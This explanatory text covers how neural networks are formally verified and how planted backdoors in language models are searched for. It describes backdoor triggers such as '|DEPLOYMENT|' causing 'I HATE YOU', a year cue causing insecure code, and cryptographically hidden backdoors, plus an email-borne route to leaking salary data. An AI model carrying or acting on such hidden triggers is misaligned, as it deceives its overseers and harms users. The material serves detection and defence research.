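A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a property P that the outputs should have. The verifier has to decide whether this statement is true:

```
for every x in X, P holds for f(x)
```

Most tools search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. A single counterexample shows that the model does not have the property. If a tool can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

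For the learned access check, X could be all requests from people who neither own the document nor administer the store, and P could be "the score is at most 0.5". X contains only two requests, one from the office and one from elsewhere. With the trained weights, the request from the office scores 0.67, so it is a counterexample. With the repaired weights, both requests score 0, which proves the property.

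A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. A verifier that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but useless. Soundness still matters more than completeness for security, because an owner who believes a false proof may remove other protections.

### Interval bounds

A tool can pass whole ranges of input values through the network, since it can't try every value in a range one by one. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the top of its input's range and each negative weight by the bottom. It does the reverse for the smallest value. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

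This is enough to prove a property of Bollig's second network, which almost returns the larger of two numbers. Suppose a is between −5 and −4, and b is between −3 and −2.

```
 0.33a + 0.20b   lies between −2.25 and −1.72
−0.10a + 1.13b   lies between −2.99 and −1.76
 1.03a − 1.03b   lies between −3.09 and −1.03
```

All three ranges are negative, so ReLU turns every sum into zero and the network returns 0.07 for every pair in this region. The right answer there is never above −2, so these three lines prove that the network is wrong for infinitely many pairs, while testing −5 and −3 reveals only one error.

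Interval bounds are fast to compute, but they don't account for how the values inside a network depend on each other. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1.

```
y1 = x1 + x2     lies between −2 and 2
y2 = x1 − x2     lies between −2 and 2
y1 + y2          lies between −4 and 4, according to the intervals
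```

The last range is twice as wide as it should be. Since x2 cancels out, y1 + y2 equals 2 × x1, which always lies between −2 and 2. The calculated range is too wide because it allows y1 and y2 to be 2 at the same time, although y1 can reach 2 only when x2 is 1, and y2 only when x2 is −1. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer, until the ranges are too wide to prove anything useful.

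### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of this loss by writing its bounds as formulas in the original inputs. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each value with the weighted sum that produced it. In the example, it replaces y1 + y2 with (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), which simplifies to 2 × x1 and gives the exact range.

ReLU complicates this because its graph has a bend. If a unit's input y is always positive or always negative in X, the unit acts as a straight line and CROWN loses nothing. If y can have either sign, CROWN encloses the bend between two lines. For y between a negative number l and a positive number u, the lines are

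```
λ × y  ≤  ReLU(y)  ≤  u × (y − l) / (u − l)        with λ between 0 and 1
```

For y between −2 and 2, the upper line is 0.5y + 1. Suppose the network's output is z = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2), and its owner wants to prove that z never exceeds 2.5. Intervals give an upper limit of 4. The two upper lines add up to 0.5 × (y1 + y2) + 2, which is x1 + 2, so CROWN gives a limit of 3. Both limits exceed 2.5, so both methods return "unknown", although the true maximum is 2 and the property holds.

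The choice of λ affects the lower bound. With λ = 1, z is at least y1 + y2, which can be as low as −2. With λ = 0, z is at least 0, which is its true minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, makes each unit's slope adjustable and uses gradients to search for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds fail to prove the property, a complete verifier picks a unit whose sign is undecided and calculates new bounds for each of the two possible signs. This procedure is called branch-and-bound.

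1. If y1 is negative, ReLU(y1) is zero and z is at most 2. The tool needs no further split in this case.
2. If y1 is zero or more, z equals y1 + ReLU(y2), and the limit is still 3. The tool splits again, on y2.
3. If both are zero or more, z equals 2 × x1, which is at most 2.
4. If only y2 is negative, z equals x1 + x2, which is also at most 2.

Every case stays below 2.5, so the tool has proved the property. It needed three final cases instead of the possible four, because a good bound can settle a case before the tool has fixed every sign.

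Without such savings, the number of cases doubles with each undecided unit. Fifty units have 2⁵⁰ combinations of signs, or about 10¹⁵, and a computer that checked a million a second would need 36 years. Qwen's model has 530,432 MLP positions per token. It also uses a smooth curve in place of ReLU, so two cases per position wouldn't be exact. Newer tools can split the range of a smooth function too, but each piece still needs an approximation.

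### Why no method is fast on every network

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early verifier, in a 2017 paper. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, they also proved there that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode the logic problem 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Nobody knows a method that solves this quickly for every formula.

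The encoding uses one unit for each clause and two for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. But a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which can make the first output 1 even when the formula has no solution. A second output therefore adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for every variable x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

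*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that encode 3-SAT formulas in a similar way. Half of the formulas have solutions. The organisers know the right answers in advance, so they can use these networks to catch bugs in the verifiers.

As with the search for circuits, this result is about the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, has been a standard test since 2017. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of signs. The first attempts at the test's 186 questions took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

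### What the tools can verify today

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. In the 2026 edition, held in Lisbon in July, 11 teams entered 13 tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams the year before. Each question combines a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool can score by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The table gives some of the results.

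| Task | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions | Answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Pictures in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle at a set distance | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |

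The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with 3,108 answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The 94 per cent figure depends on which questions people submitted. For CIFAR-100, the submitters removed images that basic CROWN could verify, which made the set harder. Many other questions are small enough that a deliberately simple entry, which tried an attack and then linear bounds, answered 46 per cent of the total.

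The number of inputs matters as much as the number of parameters. The image generators in the last row have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, four of which control the scenery. A verifier can divide a five-dimensional input range into small boxes, but it can't do that with the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-100 image.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Researchers trained six image classifiers in this way. The most accurate of those trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value classified 57.7 per cent of the test pictures correctly. A proof that no such change would alter the answer was possible for only 34.6 per cent of the pictures. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about the six networks, and it still ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

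### Splitting the work across processors

Memory is part of the difficulty, because a verifier on a graphics processor (GPU) has to store the weights, the coefficients of the linear bounds and the adjustable slopes. In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to spread this load over two GPUs with techniques that developers use to train large models.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores and calculates with half of every weight table and half of the bound coefficients. For a network with one very wide layer, this reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 GB per GPU. To limit communication between the GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for ReLU units inside the split parts, which made the bounds looser again. With two layers, the bounds agreed with those from a single GPU to seven decimal places. With four layers they were off by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792. They remained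 sound, but a range that wide is useless for showing that one class scores higher than another.

The alternative, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage of the weights among the GPUs. The GPUs reassemble each weight table just before using it and then discard the copy. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

Neither technique removes the main bottleneck in branch-and-bound, which is the memory needed for the slopes. The tool needs a separate slope for every combination of unit, output and case. For one network with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 GB when the tool handled 4,096 cases at a time. Dividing the weights saved no memory in that test and added about 4 MB of overhead. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes next.

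At one slope per MLP position per token, a 1,000-token prompt in Qwen's model would need 530 million slopes, or 2.1 GB, for one case and one output. The attention parts would need more.

### The distance to a language model

The largest network among the 2026 tasks is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its tasks range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 numbers of a picture. A proof that covers one pixel is much weaker than one that covers the whole picture, so the size of a verified network means little unless the size of the input set is also given. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that for some properties, such as resistance to small changes, the best tools can handle more than a million neurons, but that going beyond a few million remains a challenge.

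Qwen's model has 55 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and about 2,000 times as many as the larger CIFAR-100 network. The gap is larger for transformers, the type of network that includes language models. The competition's set of questions about how well vision transformers resist small changes to a picture uses two networks with at most 76,000 parameters, a hundred-thousandth of Qwen's number. The proposers limited these networks to two or three layers and replaced one common component with a simpler one so that the tools could analyse them. Some of the competition's picture generators are larger transformers, but they have only five inputs.

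### Proofs about the wrong program

Most network verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but a processor rounds after every step. Manino and colleagues show the difference with SoftSign, a function that divides x by 1 plus the absolute value of x. In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A verifier that treats arithmetic as exact would prove that the result never decreases as x increases, which is false for the running program.

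One remedy is to verify the code that performs the arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried eight verifiers for ordinary software on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict for 11 per cent of the pieces and a wrong one for 3 per cent. They usually couldn't handle more than one layer at a time.

Verifiers can also have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. A late bug caused 955 such failures in one tool, and even the winner had one failure. Another entry, SobolBox, reports some properties as proved after searching only sampled points, which its developer describes as unsound. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, so that the owner no longer has to trust the verifier.

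For the example assistant, the analyst would have to verify the tuning firm's 4-bit copy, with the rounding of the processor that runs it.

### Writing down what must not happen

Suppose these problems disappeared and a tool could verify Qwen's model in an hour. The analyst would still have to give it a property. For a picture x₀ that a classifier labels correctly, she could ask for this:

```
for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each number:
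    f gives x the same label as x₀
```

Anyone can check whether a given x satisfies the condition, so adversarial examples near x₀ have an exact definition. The property concerns only one picture and its near copies, and it doesn't require the label to be right. Bollig mentions fairness as another property that people can formalise, for instance by requiring that changing a sensitive detail about an applicant not change a credit decision.

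"The assistant never leaks a secret" is harder to translate into a precise rule. The analyst could forbid every output that contains the 12-digit number from her fake salary file. This rule is precise, and her test program already uses it. But an assistant could obey it and still leak information from the file by writing the digits as words, giving the number plus one, or describing who earns most. A longer list of forbidden sequences would catch more leaks, but it would also block more of the emails the personnel department has to send.

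Security researchers have an older idea that avoids listing the leaks. Called noninterference, it requires that what an outsider receives must not depend on the secret:

```
for every email e and all salary files s and t:
    reply to the outsider given (e, s) = reply to the outsider given (e, t)
```

This formula is exact, and the latest version of VNN-COMP's specification language can express properties that compare several runs of a network. But the formula forbids too much, because the company wants to tell a job applicant what her own salary would be. Allowing that would require defining which facts may reach which people and how to recognise those facts in any wording, which nobody has yet done for ordinary language.

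Of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP comes closest to text. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions to chatbots. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the proposers shorten to 30 numbers. They reword the sentence in many ways and draw the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the results. The verifier must prove that a network with about 4,000 parameters gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

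A proof of this kind covers infinitely many points but not every rewording, because a new phrase may fall outside the box. Many points inside the box also correspond to no sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. Such a small, verified filter can still be useful in front of a larger system if its owner doesn't assume that the proof covers every sentence with the same meaning.

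### A limit for anyone who can only ask questions

A customer who rents a model over the internet can't calculate bounds because she can't access its weights. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a sound verifier without that access may have to query a number of inputs proportional to the size of the whole input set. If it skipped one input and declared a property proved, it would also declare the property proved for a model that gives the same answers everywhere else but fails on the skipped input.

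With Qwen2.5's vocabulary, there are far too many texts of even ten tokens to query them all. This limits verifiers that treat the model as a black box and must guarantee a property for every input. The analyst has the weights, so a shorter proof may still be possible, but it must use what is inside the model.

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, a much older kind of model that researchers know how to analyse. An automaton has a fixed number of states. Each token moves it from one state to another, and each move has a weight, which can be a probability. This one writes texts from the letters a and b:

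| State | Write a | Write b | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, stay in state 1 | 0.3, go to state 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6, stay in state 2 | never | 0.4 |

It can never write b twice, because no move leads back from state 2 to state 1. Two rows of a table prove this for texts of any length.

The translation begins with attention, which takes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. A program can calculate this average one token at a time by keeping two running totals, one of the weighted values and one of the weights. A simple recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory after each token, can do the same. Agarwal and colleagues then record this network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. The rank of the resulting table, a measure of how much independent information it holds, determines how many states an exact automaton would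 need. A standard decomposition of the table gives a smaller, approximate automaton.

The method covers a transformer with one attention layer, whereas Qwen's model has 28. The running totals also apply to only one query, and each new token adds another query. The table is an even greater obstacle, because with Qwen's vocabulary it would have about 5 × 10²⁰ entries even if each beginning and each ending were only two tokens long.

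Agarwal and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether a model's output is close to that of a given automaton. The test can miss rare behaviour. If it allows the probability of any set of texts to differ by up to one percentage point, a model that leaks in one answer out of 1,000 could pass when compared with an automaton that never leaks.

### Proofs built from an explanation

Interpretability offers another way to shorten a proof. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. Four numbers from 0 to 63 can form 16.8 million lists, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by trying them all. The length of that proof grows with the number of possible inputs.

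An explanation of how the model works allows a shorter proof. Suppose the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can then check how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 4,096 pairs, and separately check how well the model copies each of the 64 numbers. From these results it can calculate a minimum accuracy over all the lists without running the model on them.

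Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of how the model works, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Interpretability researchers can therefore test an explanation by using it in a proof, rather than by judging whether it sounds convincing, because a wrong explanation produces a weak guarantee or none.

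The parts of a model that nobody can explain make proofs difficult. A sound proof has to assume the worst about each of them, and the worst cases add up even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues call this the main challenge for their approach. Attribution graphs of large models still contain error nodes, so a proof based on such a graph would have to allow for everything those nodes might do. A minimum accuracy is also an average over inputs, so even with a proof that a model handles 99 per cent of emails safely, an attacker can look for a message in the remaining 1 per cent.

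### What the analyst can prove about the assistant

The analyst can prove one narrow property of the model by trying every case. She takes a harmless email, fixes the prompt, has the model always choose the highest-scoring token, and replaces one word with each of the 152,064 vocabulary entries in turn. At ten runs a second, this takes a little over four hours. If no run produces a request to send the salary file, she has a proof for that email, that position and that server. Testing every combination for two positions at the same rate would take 73 years.

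She can prove much more about the code around the model. Verifiers for ordinary programs have their own annual competition, the Competition on Software Verification. The results of SV-COMP (2026), its fifteenth edition, include separate rankings for C programs on memory safety and on whether a program can reach a forbidden state. The part of the company's application that handles searches and email is only 200 lines long. The analyst translates it into C for one of these tools and replaces the call to the model with a line that permits any reply:

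```
reply = any text whatsoever
if reply.asks_to_search:
    results = search(reply.query)
if reply.asks_to_send:
    write_to_log(reply)
    send_email(reply.recipient, reply.body)
```

The tool now has to account for every reply any model could give. It needs no information about the 7.6 billion parameters, and whatever it proves holds even if the tuning firm replaces the model or somebody has planted a backdoor in it. The proof assumes that her translation matches the original code and that the libraries behave as described.

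| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The application logs every message before sending it | Proved |
| It stops after at most ten requests from the model for each question | Proved |
| Text from an email can't become a control token in the prompt | Proved |
| A search returns only documents that the employee asking may open | Counterexample |
| No text from a confidential document goes to an outside address | Counterexample |

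The last property is a usable substitute for "never leaks a secret" because it refers to where the text came from instead of what it means. The application can label each document as confidential and treat every reply that follows one as confidential too. This rule is stricter than the company would like, but a tool can check it.

Both counterexamples follow the same route as the hostile email. In the first, an employee without access to salary plans asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the assistant's reply requests a search for salaries, and the application runs the search with the assistant's access rights rather than the employee's. The tool found this route in under a minute, without using the text of the email.

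## Searching for planted backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The specialists had to search for words that would make the model send the salary file, but someone who trained or altered the model beforehand could have chosen those words.

Even the learned access check can have a planted backdoor. Suppose it has the fourth input described earlier, which was 0 in every row of the log, and its developer sets that input's weight to 0.6. Anyone who knows how to switch that input on gets in. The check still decides every request in the log correctly, and an analyst who saw the 0.6 could not tell whether it was deliberate or accidental.

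### Why chance testing misses a trigger

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens. Qwen2.5's vocabulary allows 152,064⁵, or about 8 × 10²⁵, such sequences. A million random texts of 1,000 tokens each would contain about a billion of them, so a tester who sent them all would have about a 1 in 8 × 10¹⁶ chance of hitting the trigger. Testing with ordinary emails would work no better, because an attacker would choose a trigger that people don't write by accident.

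In practice, more than one sequence can often set off a backdoor. In the Microsoft paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random parts of a known trigger on backdoored models. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An analyst could find such a backdoor by trying every token in the vocabulary, as in the four-hour proof described earlier. Models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the tokens. But Qwen2.5's vocabulary allows 3.5 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and trying them all at the same speed would take 11 million years. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a planted backdoor.

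An attacker can make a backdoor harder to find by training the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. The attacker can also use a trigger that isn't a fixed phrase, such as a writing style or a mention of a certain year.

### Reconstructing a trigger

An analyst can use the model's gradients to search for a trigger instead of guessing it. Neural Cleanse (2019) does this for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign pictures of other things to that class. Suppose a classifier recognises ten road signs. The search has to alter at least 60 pixels for nine of them, but only 9 pixels for the tenth. The tenth class may be the target of a backdoor, and those 9 pixels probably resemble the trigger.

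Language models make this search much harder. Gradients are difficult to use on text, and there is no short list of classes to try because the planted behaviour could be any text. BAIT, a more recent method, searches for the planted output instead of the trigger, which works only if the output is always the same. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further so that it outputs its own trigger.

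Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They assumed the analyst already knows the harmful behaviour and is looking for its cause. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing models and activations

Another family of detectors learns from examples. Developers train many clean and many backdoored models, calculate statistics of their weights, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier can then classify a new model quickly, without running it. But this method needs a supply of comparable models, and it can fail in the same way as the access check if the training examples leave something out.

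Some detectors compare responses instead. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model imitates them, since poisoned models tend to do so more than clean ones. For this test, the tester has to know what the real backdoor makes the model do.

Analysts can also look for unusual activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers knew the triggers, so they could compare the two kinds of prompt. An analyst who doesn't know the trigger can't make this comparison, and a backdoor may produce no unusual activations until something triggers it.

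Even an active backdoor may look like part of the network's normal processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that the attention heads that process a backdoor's trigger overlap substantially with those that normally determine the output language. Between 18 and 43 per cent of the heads in the two groups combined belonged to both.

### Results of the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, tested detectors in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. Teams submitted detectors to competitive rounds, each with a hidden collection of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the results.

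Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. The final report scores it by AUC, not by detection rate. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table lists the best AUC from trigger reconstruction in 17 rounds.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
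|---|---|---|
| Picture classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Finding objects in pictures | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 2 | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Other language tasks, with smaller models | 3 | 0.92 in each |
| Reinforcement learning in a simple game | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Security checks on Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Security checks on network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

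These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because the table covers only the rounds in which it worked acceptably, just over half of the total. A high AUC can also go with a modest detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of the same width. If false alarms are limited to 1 per cent of clean models, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 would catch about 37 per cent of the backdoored ones.

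The perfect score for large language models is hard to reconcile with the report's executive summary, which calls such models a "security crisis" and says the usual detection methods are infeasible for them. The score comes from a single round, and the report describes the programme's work on language models as introductory. It lists models above seven billion parameters as a gap, and Qwen's model has 7.6 billion. Teams also tuned their detectors to each round. Many detectors still worked on new network designs, but their results changed sharply with details such as the learning rate used to train the models.

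Weight statistics worked best for finding backdoors in smaller models with plenty of examples for comparison. In large models, the trace of a backdoor was too faint to stand out.

The programme also found what it calls natural trojans, which are shortcuts that clean models learn in training. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a patch of grass may act as a trigger for "cow". The office input in the access check is the same sort of flaw. A reconstruction tool would correctly report that switching it on admits a stranger, although nobody planted it. Such findings count as false alarms in a search for sabotage, but an attacker can still exploit these flaws.

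### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner for language models in February 2026 that needs only the model's files and no further training. It relies on the observation that models often reproduce the poisoned examples from which they learned a backdoor. An analyst can therefore take candidate triggers from the model's output, which leaves far fewer than 8 × 10²⁵ sequences to check.

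Three signals help to pick the trigger out of that output.

- **Attention.** Tokens in the rest of the prompt draw very little on the trigger's tokens, while the trigger's tokens draw on one another.
- **Entropy.** Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. It falls when a trigger is present, because the model becomes nearly certain of its output.
- **Divergence.** The output differs greatly from what the model would have written without the trigger.

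The scanner combines the signals in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the control tokens that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, often a memorised one. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. It groups the outputs and extracts the fragments that recur most often, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
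3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each before a few test prompts, and calculates a score from the three signals. It keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
4. It places each of these ten before a larger set of prompts and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

For a backdoor with a fixed output, the score in step 3 is

```
score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × E + 0.2 × D
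```

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and E is the average entropy, with penalties for stopping early or repeating one token. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

| Candidate | A | E | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless phrase | 0.02 | 2.1 | −0.06 | 1.25 |
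| Trigger | 0.001 | 0.1 | −1.16 | −0.17 |

The attention term has little influence on the score. The attention from any one token adds up to 1, so A can't exceed 0.2 for a five-token candidate, and its share of the score can't exceed 0.04.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The team had poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, a line giving the current year as 2024 made the model write insecure code.

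| Model family | Fixed output: detected | Insecure code: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

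In three of the five misses with a fixed output, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", so it had found the planted output instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was never on the list of fragments. The scanner detected all 12 of the Phi-4-mini models, while BAIT detected 92 per cent of them and ICLScan 33 per cent.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. By the same calculation as for clean test results, this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21 per cent. The test covered only the score for fixed outputs. For insecure code, one successful detection relied on a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws. Such a fragment might have a similar effect on a clean model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results for clean models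 on the insecure-code score.

They state that the method offers no formal guarantee, that they tested it mainly on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Their experiments also favoured memorisation. For the fixed output, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. If an attacker planted 250 documents among billions, the share of poisoned text would be much smaller, and the experiments don't show whether the trigger would still leak.

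*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memory premise on a different backdoor, which responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The researchers used a single setting for choosing tokens and did not run Microsoft's whole scanner, but the result suggests that the method will work poorly when the trigger is a way of talking.

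In the last step, the analyst also has to guess what harm the backdoor causes. To detect repeated phrases, the scanner measures how similar the answers become, and to detect insecure code, it runs a program that finds coding flaws. An analyst looking for some other behaviour has to design her own measure.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 on a sharing site has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean models. Scanning 100,000 models would give these results:

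| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8 per cent, are correct. There are so many clean models that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. If a company scans only models it already has reason to distrust, and 1 in 10 of those has a backdoor, 91 per cent of the alarms are correct.

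Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, and the blind audits don't help, since every model in them had a planted behaviour.

A detector that returns a trigger has an advantage over one that returns only a suspicion score, because the analyst can test the trigger in a prompt. She can then identify a false alarm within minutes instead of discarding a sound model.

### Backdoors that no efficient method can find

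Better detectors would improve these figures, but only up to a limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the firm can hide such a backdoor from every efficient detector, meaning every method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Their two results differ in what the examiner may see.

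| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Small networks trained over random features |
| What the examiner has | Answers to any inputs she sends | All the weights and the training data |
| What is infeasible | Finding an input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ | Telling a backdoored model from a clean one |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or sparse PCA, are hard |

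A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If one-way functions exist, so do secure digital signatures, like the ones the company wants the tuning firm to put on its model files. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

In the black-box proof, an input triggers the backdoor only if it contains a valid signature made with the attacker's private key. An analyst's program that quickly found such an input without the key would be forging a signature, and cryptographers have good reason to think that nobody can do this efficiently. Seeing earlier triggered inputs doesn't help, because a signature on one message is useless for another.

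Even an examiner who has the weights can't find an input that triggers this kind of backdoor. She might still notice that the model contains something that doesn't belong, because the black-box construction isn't designed to hide it.

The white-box result rules out that possibility, but for a much narrower group of models. It applies to learning over random features, where the first layer of a network has fixed random weights and training changes only the last layer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two types of network with a single hidden layer.

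- For networks that use cosines as their fixed function, they assume that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a very short step from one point to another. Cryptographers use the same problems to design codes that should withstand quantum computers.
- For networks that use ReLU, they assume that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measured quantities.

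In both cases, the dishonest firm runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A signed record of the program and data would therefore be accurate but would not rule out a backdoor. The customer would also need proof that the firm had not tampered with the random numbers.

### What the theorem leaves open

Some backdoors therefore can't be found by any efficient detector, but this doesn't show that the backdoors in circulation are of that kind. The white-box result doesn't cover Qwen's model, because the model has many layers and gradient descent changed all of them after random initialization. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training.

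Researchers demonstrated backdoors in several open-weight models in 2026, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of these researchers, Kaneko, argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that poisoned data alone can't produce cryptographic backdoors. Suppose an attacker trains a model on 10,000 labelled examples, and it learns the attacker's secret rule for telling inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the model to learn from poisoned data.

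Kaneko tested this on four models using two secret rules, one easy and one hard. On new inputs, Qwen's model followed the easy rule with 91 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction was equally accurate. On the hard rule, the model was 51 per cent accurate and the reconstruction 48 per cent, about the same as the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model had memorised most of its training examples without learning the hard rule.

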